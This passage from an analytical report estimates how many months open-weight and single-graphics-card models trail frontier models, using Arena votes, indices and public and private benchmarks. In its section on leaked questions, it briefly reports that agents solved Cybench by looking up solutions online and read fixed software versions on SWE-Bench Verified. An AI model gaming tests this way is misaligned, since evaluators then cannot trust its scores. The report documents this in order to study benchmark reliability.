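The lags of the actual models changed less dramatically. In Epoch AI's table, four single-card models set a new Arena record for their group between June 2024 and July 2025. Under the threshold-crossing rule, they trailed the frontier by 7.6 months (Gemma 2 27B), 9.8 months (QwQ-32B), 4.6 months (Gemma 3 27B) and 7.8 months (an updated Qwen3 30B-A3B). All four lags are shorter than the supposed average.

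Part of the difference arises because threshold-crossing measures the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest, but the early models probably account for more of it. Before June 2024, every single-card model in the table had an Arena rating of 1,225 or less, while the oldest frontier model in the table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, already had 1,275. Llama 3 8B, for example, came out in April 2024 with a rating of 1,225, so it trailed by at least ten months, but the exact lag can't be determined from these data. An analyst can still estimate a lag for such a model by extending a trend line back to before the first frontier score.

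Missing scores may also have lengthened the Arena lag. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored higher than any other single-card model in the table on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but the table has no Arena rating for it or for several other strong reasoning models. QwQ-32B's result suggests that voters might not have liked these models anyway.

By the end of July 2025, the lag on human votes no longer stood out. The updated Qwen3 30B-A3B trailed the frontier by 7.8 months on Arena, the same as on two other measures, and by 5.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On Arena and those two measures, o1 was the first frontier model at its level. The upper end of the "6 to 12 months" range therefore overstates how far single-graphics-card models trailed on human votes when the study came out.

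Even so, the small models' early weakness on Arena was probably real. They were better at answering exam questions than at handling the varied prompts users typed in, and their developers took longer to improve how they handled those prompts.

### Kimi K3 and the opposite pattern

For very large open models, human votes can give the shortest lag. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Arena's voters preferred it to every leading American model at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* lists Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it beat. According to NDTV, no Chinese model had topped the front-end coding ranking before. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and ranked above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8.

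K3 had no lag on front-end coding but trailed by one to six months on combined indices, depending on the index and the method. It was not yet an open-weight model, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Axios cautioned that K3 had been available for only a few hours and that early results might overstate how reliably it handles real work.

K3 was unusual in taking first place, but other open models had also come close. In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) tracks Arena ratings from 2023 to 2026 and lists DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, GLM-5.2 and K3 as open models that caught up with the best closed models. None built a substantial lead, and closed developers moved ahead again each time.

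So human votes don't necessarily put open models further behind. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times as many as an RTX 5090 can hold, and would need nearly 50 of the cards for its weights alone. A model that large can store a great deal of general knowledge that small models lack and Arena's visitors are likely to need. This is a plausible explanation for the contrast with single-card models, though one leaderboard in one month is weak evidence.

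### Single-card models in 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in late February 2026. Alibaba's hosted version, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scores 144.9 in the ECI table that Epoch AI published in May. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released in February 2025, and o3 (147.3), released in April 2025, which puts the lag at ten to twelve months.

The score's confidence interval is wide, running from 141.0 to 151.4. The lower end is close to o3-mini's score, which would make the lag about 13 months, and the upper end is above GPT-5's, which would make it about three months. The interval overstates the uncertainty in the lag because the models' scores share some of their errors, but the estimate of ten to twelve months is still imprecise.

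Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, came out in April. Epoch AI gave the hosted version 145.2 points, only 0.3 more than its predecessor. It still scored below o3, which was by then a year old, so it lagged by a year or slightly more.

These two are probably not the best single-card models of their time. The "A3B" in their names means that they use only three billion of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI notes that such models do worse than models of the same total size that use every parameter for every token. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all of its parameters, alongside Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The 27B model takes up less memory but scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 37 for the 35B model.

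Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) bases its title on that score of 42, which equals GPT-5's at medium reasoning effort. Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. Both comparisons are with GPT-5 at less than full strength, and both small models do much worse than GPT-5 at recalling facts.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so the frontier had reached 42 points by then. Qwen3.5 27B therefore lagged by at least 6.6 months on the index, and Gemma 4 31B by at least 7.8. The lags would be longer if an older model had already reached those scores.

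Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.5 27B a score of 86% on GPQA-Diamond. The first model to reach that level in Epoch AI's table is xAI's Grok 4, which scored 87% in July 2025. That makes the lag 7.6 months, close to the 7.4 months in the 2025 study. The match deserves little weight, because the two scores come from different evaluators and frontier models had clustered in the mid-80s. If Qwen3.5 27B had scored one point lower, its lag would have been 8.7 months.

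Developers' own figures for the April models give similar lags. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reports 86.0% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B. Compared with the same frontier scores, Qwen is a little over nine months behind and Gemma almost ten.

These 2026 lags are all within or very near the earlier range of 6 to 12 months. They come from tests and indices, so they don't show whether single-card models have kept gaining on the frontier in human votes. The earlier study did not use the ECI, so the longer lag on that index isn't a sign that small models have fallen further behind since 2025.

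Alibaba released the newest candidate, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026. It scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report. This score cannot be compared with Qwen3.5 27B's score of 42, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in October and scores on the new version are much lower.

Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on the new version, five points ahead of the next three single-card models and three behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which is itself far behind the frontier. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports 58 points for the October leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 32 for the best open models whose weights were already available. Qwen4-35B-A3B is therefore at least 33 points behind the frontier. Converting that gap to months would require knowing when a frontier model would first have scored 25 on the new version.

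Qwen4-35B-A3B has no real lead on Artificial Analysis' second index, the Progress Index, which compares models from different years. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked Nanbeige4.3-33B first with 306 points, 52 more than Gemma 4 31B. By 5 December, the Korean edition of the list, *소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)*, gave Nanbeige 299 points and both Qwen4-35B-A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini 300. The list shows rapid progress among small models since the spring, but it leaves out frontier models, so it doesn't measure how far small models lag behind them.

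It is also unclear whether Qwen4-35B-A3B belongs in the single-card group. 智东西 reported in a headline that it runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, which is about right for 35 billion compressed parameters. But the model's download page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion. At the usual compression, those would take almost 29 gibibytes, leaving about one on an RTX 5090 for everything else. The model is too big for the single-card group unless the extra parameters can stay off the card.

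## Is the lag longer on tests the developers could not see?

Open models usually trail by more on private tests, but not on all of them, and secrecy may not be the reason. The broadest comparison comes from the team that runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In 2026 the team applied the threshold-crossing method to nine public and eight private benchmarks and measured about 110 lags. It estimated the current lag at four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

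In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real. But the lag in hacking has shrunk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, notes that AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

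### How solid is the eight to ten months?

Most benchmarks don't test every model. If a benchmark skipped the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, the lag at that threshold comes out too long. The WeirdML team used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to judge for each crossing whether an untested model would probably have changed the result, and published Claude's reasons. The team overruled it in several cases, always to accept a lag that Claude had rejected.

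The team also checked who had produced the scores on each benchmark. Six of the 17 were clean, meaning one independent group had tested every model in the same way. Epoch AI had done this for GPQA-Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for an American mathematics competition. The other three were private: WeirdML itself, the trick questions of SimpleBench, and the time horizons measured by METR, a research group that tests AI agents.

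Among the public tests, most scores for GSM8K and MMLU came from the developers, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, accepts results from anyone. So in comparing public tests with private ones, the study also compares, to some extent, developers' own scores with other people's. If open developers score their own models more generously than closed developers do, the lag measured on public tests is too short for a reason unrelated to whether the questions were secret.

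Testing a single model can also change the private lag a lot. V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The team left out CAISI's score of 46% because CAISI had used its own settings. An official score close to 46% would have added some lags of about five months, measured from models released in November 2025, and some of eight or nine months at lower thresholds. The team agreed that scores like this could affect its results.

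Threshold-crossing tends to give longer lags than a comparison at the model's own level. The eight to ten months can therefore fairly be compared with the four to six months on public tests, but not with the four months that Epoch AI found on the ECI.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, test by test

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro avoids many of these problems because CAISI ran both the public and private tests itself. The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models V4 Pro matched on DeepSeek's own list of tests.

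| Test | Subject | Access | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | Public | 74% | 79% | −5 |
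| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | Programming | Private | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | −17 |

V4 Pro did worst, relative to Opus 4.6, on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated, as one would expect if public scores overstate its ability. (The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are "semi-private", so a few outside parties may have seen them.) But V4 Pro did almost as badly on the public CTF-Archive-Diamond, although CAISI estimated that score from only part of the test.

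The good results in mathematics also need a caveat, because the three tests are too easy to show much of a deficit, whether or not their questions are public. All three use advanced high-school problems, and even GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, scored at least 90% on each.

CAISI's overall match, GPT-5, also hides a wide spread. When CAISI (2025) evaluated an earlier open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it published scores for GPT-5 on four of the same public tests. V4 Pro beat them all:

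- 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified
- 90% against 87% on GPQA-Diamond
- 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME-2025
- 96% against 92% on SMT 2025

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. If it didn't, V4 Pro was less than eight months behind on these four tests and must have been further behind on some of the others for its average to match GPT-5's level. ARC-AGI-2 had a lot of influence on that average because CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test of the nine.

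### GLM-5.2 on two programming tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

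The two estimates cover different things, since Z.ai's claim was about coding and CAISI's match was an average over several subjects. CAISI's programming scores allow a more direct comparison. (The scores for Opus 4.6 come from the V4 Pro evaluation.)

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
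| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, so it is safer to compare odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and five times on PortBench, so most of the gap does not show up on the public test.

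By contrast, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is about the same on both tests, with Opus 4.8's odds of success about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's. The SWE-Bench Verified results alone contradict Z.ai's claim, at least under CAISI's settings.

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic gained eight points on SWE-Bench Verified but less than one on PortBench, the same pattern that people usually blame on open developers. Either Anthropic also improved its models mainly on familiar kinds of programming task, or PortBench measures a specific skill that GPT-5.5 happens to have. In PortBench, a model rewrites a whole tool in another language, and CAISI scores it by the share of hidden checks the new program passes. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs, and a model can be good at one task and mediocre at the other without having seen any test questions.

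These scores also don't show that GLM-5.2's lag in months is longer on PortBench. Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months before GLM-5.2, beat it on both tests, so the lag is at least 4.3 months on each. CAISI would have to publish PortBench scores for older frontier models before the two lags could be compared.

### Did CAISI choose tests that favour American models?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also contrasts CAISI's chart, where the American lead seems to widen, with the Artificial Analysis index, where it has stayed roughly constant.

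There is good reason to ask whether politics influences CAISI's evaluations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

In response to the suspicion of cherry-picking, CAISI says it committed to the whole suite before seeing V4 Pro's results. One of its charts shows only tests on which V4 Pro lagged, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite. Fixing the suite in advance prevented CAISI from dropping tests that V4 Pro did well on, but it could still have chosen subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. The September 2025 evaluation had found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking,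 the two subjects that CAISI's own PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond test. Still, a government body concerned with national security would want to test hacking regardless of who was ahead.

The disagreement over whether the lag is changing is separate from the question of how long it is. CAISI writes in its evaluation that the American frontier "tends to lead" by about eight months, which is consistent with a constant lag. The drop from eight months to six may partly come from a change of tests, because CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment omits ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 Pro did worst relative to Opus 4.6.

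CAISI's efforts to get good results from Chinese models are better evidence of fairness. It ran both models on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### Flat-pack furniture

A private test can still resemble the public ones that developers train for. Epoch AI has built a test that few developers would think to train for. Its staff bought three pieces of IKEA furniture, assembled them with deliberate mistakes, and took 60 photographs along the way. The model gets a photograph, the official manual, and tools for zooming in and running Python code. It must determine whether the assembly is correct and, if not, which step went wrong and how. According to Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA*, Epoch AI sometimes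 kept building after a mistake so that the faulty step would not always be the last one visible.

The best score rose from 28%, by Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, to 80%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺* (2026) notes that the best of them, Kimi K3, had trailed by only 4.4 months on the ECI.

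With only 60 photographs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. Frontier scores rose about 5 points a month, so chance alone could easily move the estimated lag by a month or two. The uncertainty is larger still because the photographs come from only three builds. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* quotes Epoch AI as cautioning that it is hard to know how far the results apply to other physical tasks.

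A simpler explanation than unfamiliarity is that open models are weaker at understanding pictures. IT之家 reports that V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, two of the leading open models, don't accept images. K3 therefore had less competition here than on a text-only test, which makes a longer lag for open models as a group more likely.

### Kimi K3's lag runs from one month to more than seven

K3's scores on a range of tests show that whether a test was secret is, on its own, a poor predictor of the lag. The table gives each lag counted back from K3's announcement on 16 July 2026, except for the furniture test, where it gives Epoch AI's figure.

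| Measure | Access | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | Private | 1.2 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Public | At least 2.8 |
| ECI (many subjects) | Mixed | 4.4 |
| Furniture assembly | New and unusual | About 7 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | Private | At least 7 |

AA-Briefcase uses a fully private dataset to test how well models work through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a rating of 1,543 for K3, second only to the 1,574 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out 37 days earlier. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by almost 200 points, while K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, was rated 816. The leading open model was therefore closer to the frontier on this private test than on almost any public measure.

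FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, gives the opposite result. K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, according to scaling01.

K3 did badly on ExploitBench even though the benchmark is public. ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 scored 32.2% overall and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

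The frontier had been rising quickly, so a gap of 44 points does not necessarily mean a lag of years. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored only 40.7% when CAISI tested it for the GLM-5.2 assessment. That puts K3 at least 2.8 months behind, and possibly not much more.

How familiar a task is seems to affect the lag at least as much as its subject does. K3 has one of its longest lags on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both did poorly on PortBench, a coding benchmark, but K3 almost matched the frontier at office work. These results count against the popular idea that open models keep up in mathematics and coding and fall far behind elsewhere.

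### Leaked questions

Contamination is the most obvious reason public tests would give shorter lags. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, think it likely that many benchmark datasets have ended up in training data, and that this is one reason benchmarks saturate.

A model can also find an answer during the test. CAISI caught agents solving Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by looking up solutions online. On SWE-Bench Verified, agents with internet access could look at newer versions of the software, where programmers had already fixed the bug.

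But closed developers can see public questions too. If leaks raised all models' scores equally, they would make the scores less trustworthy without giving open models an advantage. For contamination to shorten the public lag, open developers must filter their training data less carefully than closed ones, or train on test questions more deliberately. The WeirdML team suspects some mixture of the two, which is plausible, but the difference between public and private lags doesn't prove it.

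A better check would be to write new problems that match a public set as closely as possible in subject and difficulty, then give both sets to the same models. If open models' scores dropped much more than closed models' scores on the new set, leaked questions would be the likely cause.

Another method is to test models on material that appeared after they finished training. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested models on 15 security flaws in a web application. The fixes came out after the models' stated training cutoffs, and the models had no internet access during the test. Open models were still close behind the best closed ones. One small application isn't much evidence, and the researchers' company, Hacktron, sells security testing. But the method suits this question because it removes leaked answers while keeping a familiar kind of task.

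### Practising the right kind of problem

Developers can prepare a model for a test they haven't seen if they know what kind of questions to expect, because they can build practice environments that resemble the test. In these environments, a model attempts a task many times and a program marks each attempt. Much of the recent progress in language models comes from this kind of practice.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes how this could produce a lag. A few leading American labs pay very high prices for new environments, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks Chinese labs can keep up wherever someone can build an environment that mirrors a test in the Artificial Analysis index. If so, open models should do well on familiar kinds of test, even secret ones, and poorly on unfamiliar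 kinds.

K3's results mostly fit this. AA-Briefcase has secret questions, but it tests ordinary office work, which every large developer now wants its models to do. By scaling01's count, 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3's launch were agentic and another 12 tested vision. None tested hacking or serious mathematics, and K3 did badly on tests of both, ExploitBench and FrontierMath. The furniture test is a partial exception because it tests vision, but it requires a kind of visual reasoning that few other tests do.

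CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking had already found that the model's gap to GPT-5 varied widely between kinds of public test. K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, just behind GPT-5's 89.8%, and beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, but on Cybench it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%. If leaked answers were the main reason for open models' good scores, they would probably have helped more on Cybench, which is also public.

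Clark, whose company competes with Moonshot, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that made it generalise less well. Lambert also thinks that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American labs do, but he rejects the idea that this explains all their success. He writes that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but unexpectedly strong on many other tests.

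Evaluators could check whether practice explains the short lags by keeping a new kind of test secret and unchanged. They would need to run it on every major open and closed model when the model is released. If practice is the explanation, the lag should shrink over a year or two once developers start training for similar tasks. If leaked questions were the main reason for short lags, the lag should stay long for as long as the questions stay secret.

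### Faulty hosting

An evaluator who sends private test questions to a Chinese developer's own service risks leaking them. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI therefore test open models through other companies that promise not to store the data. Some of these companies run the models with small, hard-to-notice errors that lower their scores, which would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

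CAISI's results suggest that bad hosting isn't the whole explanation. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but both trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on PortBench, compared with less than 10 on SWE-Bench Verified. An outside host probably doesn't explain K3's weak FrontierMath result either, since Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

Faulty hosting could still account for part of the difference between the WeirdML team's public and private lags. Running the same private test on a typical host and on a carefully checked private server would show whether it does. If scores are several points higher on the private server, the estimated lag of eight to ten months is too long.

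### Harder tests, or different ones

The private tests in the WeirdML team's study also cover a different mix of subjects from the public ones. When the team grouped the benchmarks by subject, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning tests were private. The study therefore can't show whether the lag was longer because the tests covered reasoning or because they were private.

Difficulty is confounded with secrecy in the same way. The public group includes GSM8K and MMLU, on which the best models score close to the maximum, while the private group includes FrontierMath, which is much harder. The best models have more room to pull ahead on hard tests. This may partly explain why V4 Pro showed no deficit on school competition problems but a large one on PortBench, where even GPT-5.5 failed more than a fifth of the checks.

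To separate the effect of secrecy from that of difficulty, an evaluator could write a large set of questions, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. At first both halves should give the same lag. If the published half gave a clearly shorter lag after another year of new models, publication would be the cause, because the halves would differ in no other way. CAISI could do this with PortBench if it wrote enough new tasks.

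### Closed developers' own advantages

Some developers have also had more access to private tests than others. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI puzzles when evaluators sent them through the developers' services. If this helped closed models reach a score earlier, the measured lag of open models is too long.

The WeirdML team counts FrontierMath and ARC-AGI as two benchmarks each, because each has a harder version, so the problem could affect four of the eight private tests. The other four are WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons and a test of how well models follow very long stories. The team has published its data and code, so anyone can recalculate the lag from those four alone. If the lag fell close to the four to six months found on public tests, closed developers' early access would be a serious explanation for the difference,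 but if it stayed at eight to ten months, something else would have to explain it.

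## Is the lag longer on factual knowledge?

The lag is probably longer on factual knowledge for models that fit on a single graphics card. The best of them match the science-exam scores of frontier models from less than a year earlier, but they seem to be well over a year behind at recalling facts. Current evidence doesn't show that the largest open-weight models are that far behind on facts.

### Recalling, reasoning and recognising

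Tests called knowledge tests require quite different things of a model. In a recall test such as SimpleQA, the model must produce a fact from memory. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented the test as a way to measure hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers. Google later made SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version, by removing near-duplicates and correcting the answer key. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, about 60% of the answers are dates, people or numbers, and the largest topics are politics, science and art.

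*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), tests recall of more professional knowledge, such as law, health, business and software engineering. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics.

GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam mix recall with reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, experts with PhDs get 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access get 34%, so looking up the facts is not enough. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-level multiple-choice and short-answer questions in dozens of subjects.

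MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, and blind guessing gets about 10%. Single-card models trailed by about seven months on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond in 2025, so neither exam shows an unusual weakness in knowledge. Recall tests do. (All the scores in this section are for models without web search, which could find many of the missing facts.)

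### What a wrong answer costs

A wrong answer on the three exams costs nothing, so a model may as well guess. Recall tests are harder to score fairly, because a model that admits it doesn't know is more useful than one that makes something up. Suppose two imaginary models each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 25 |
| Wrong | 70 | 15 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |
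| Accuracy | 30% | 25% |
| F1 | 30% | 36% |
| Net score | −40 | +10 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. F1, which Google uses for SimpleQA Verified, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions the model gets right. The net score, which Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Omniscience, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially. The bold model has higher accuracy, so it knows more or at least guesses better, but the cautious model does better on the other three measures.

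A penalty for wrong answers can even rank a model with very little factual knowledge above one with a lot. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, at 1%. The model has about a billion parameters and is small enough for a phone. It can have answered only about 1% of the questions wrongly, so its net score can't have been much below −1. GPT-5 scored −10 at low and medium reasoning effort. A lag calculated from net scores would therefore imply that MiniCPM5-1B had overtaken GPT-5.

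Declining to answer also lowers a model's plain accuracy score. When Epoch AI gave models the SimpleQA Verified questions with no further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku could therefore score at most 18%, even if it could have answered more questions correctly. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Refusals fell from 15% of questions on average to under 1%. On the earlier scores, an open model that guessed freely could appear to catch up with a closed model that declined often but could have answered more questions correctly.

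The choice of questions may also make the lag look too short. The original questions had to be difficult for GPT-4, and a later, partial filter favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models probably score lower on SimpleQA Verified than they would on equally obscure questions that were not selected this way, so a new small model can match their scores sooner.

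Epoch AI's database concentrates on models near the frontier, so AA-Omniscience is more useful for measuring the lag of single-card models.

### Gemma 4 31B against the frontier

Gemma 4 31B, Google's single-card model from April 2026, got 20% of the original AA-Omniscience questions right, according to Doubleword, a hosting company that republishes Artificial Analysis' figures. It answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly, which is 65% of the whole test. Its net score is 20 minus 65, or −45, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, so it got at most 29% right, even if it never declined a question.

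Gemma's net score reflects its guessing more than its knowledge. If it had declined every question it got wrong, it would have scored +20 with the same knowledge, well above the 4.8 scored by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the test launched in November 2025. No real model avoids wrong answers that reliably, but the example shows why accuracy is the better basis for estimating a lag in knowledge.

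Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy when Gemma came out, at 56%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking in March. Gemini had come out 4.4 months before Gemma, so Gemma's lag was at least that long. This lower bound is very loose because Gemini was 36 points ahead.

An older model gives a tighter lower bound. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and it ranked third for accuracy when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November. Its successor got more than half the questions right, so Gemini 2.5 Pro very probably got more than a fifth. If the March version had already reached that level, Gemma was at least 12.3 months behind. If Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it only with the June update, the lower bound is 9.9 months.

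The frontier's speed suggests that the true lag is much longer. Accuracy at the frontier rose from 56% in November 2025 to 65% with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.35 points a month. At that speed, the lag would be:

36 points ÷ 1.35 points per month ≈ 27 months

The 27-month figure is only a rough guide because two models are not enough to establish a trend. But for the lag to be under a year, frontier accuracy would have had to rise from below 20% in early April 2025 to 56% by mid-November, more than three times as fast as it rose over the following months. The lag is therefore likely over a year, though measuring it properly would require accuracy scores for the frontier models of 2023 and 2024.

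On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 86%, a level that Grok 4 had reached 8.8 months earlier. Humanity's Last Exam, which requires both recall and reasoning, falls between GPQA-Diamond and AA-Omniscience. Gemma scored 23% on it, while GPT-5.5, released later the same month, scored 44%. GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer on that exam were 2.6 times Gemma's, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's odds on AA-Omniscience were 5.1 times Gemma's.

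Small models are still well behind the frontier at reasoning, not only at factual knowledge. GPQA-Diamond has become so easy for leading models that Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Gemma 4 31B scores 1.4% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemma 4 31B*).

The gap in recall has not closed since. In October, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing those that had become too easy and adding some new ones. Gemma still gets 20% on this version. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, gets 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemma is no longer the newest small model, and a newer one may score higher.

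Leaked questions don't seem to affect these results. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions and keeps the others private. At launch, the average net scores of 86 models on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. This difference is also a baseline for measuring the effect of publication later.

### Facts take up room

A model without search can use only the facts stored in its parameters. At the usual compression, Gemma 4 31B takes up about 17 gigabytes. Everything it has learned must fit in that space, including grammar, programming languages and ways of solving problems. Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters.

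Obscure facts take up a lot of capacity because knowing one rarely helps a model infer another. A model that has learned one minor politician's birth date still has to store the next politician's separately. It only has to store a method for solving equations once, and can then use it on any number of equations. This is probably also why distillation improves a small model's reasoning more than its recall, because a larger model's worked answers can teach the method, but the small model still lacks the capacity to store all the facts.

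The scores give some support for this. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4 may have led on accuracy in November 2025 because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. Overall ability depends less on size. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that this 27-billion-parameter model came within one point of an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. Recall is only one part of that index, so a small model can make up for weak recall with higher scores on the other parts.

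Larger models aren't necessarily better at declining questions they can't answer, though. DeepInfra's *How Open Source AI Is Closing the Gap* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a hallucination rate of 94% on AA-Omniscience, higher than Gemma's 81%. At that rate, V4 Pro would have to answer almost half the questions correctly to reach a net score of zero.

### The largest open models and Humanity's Last Exam

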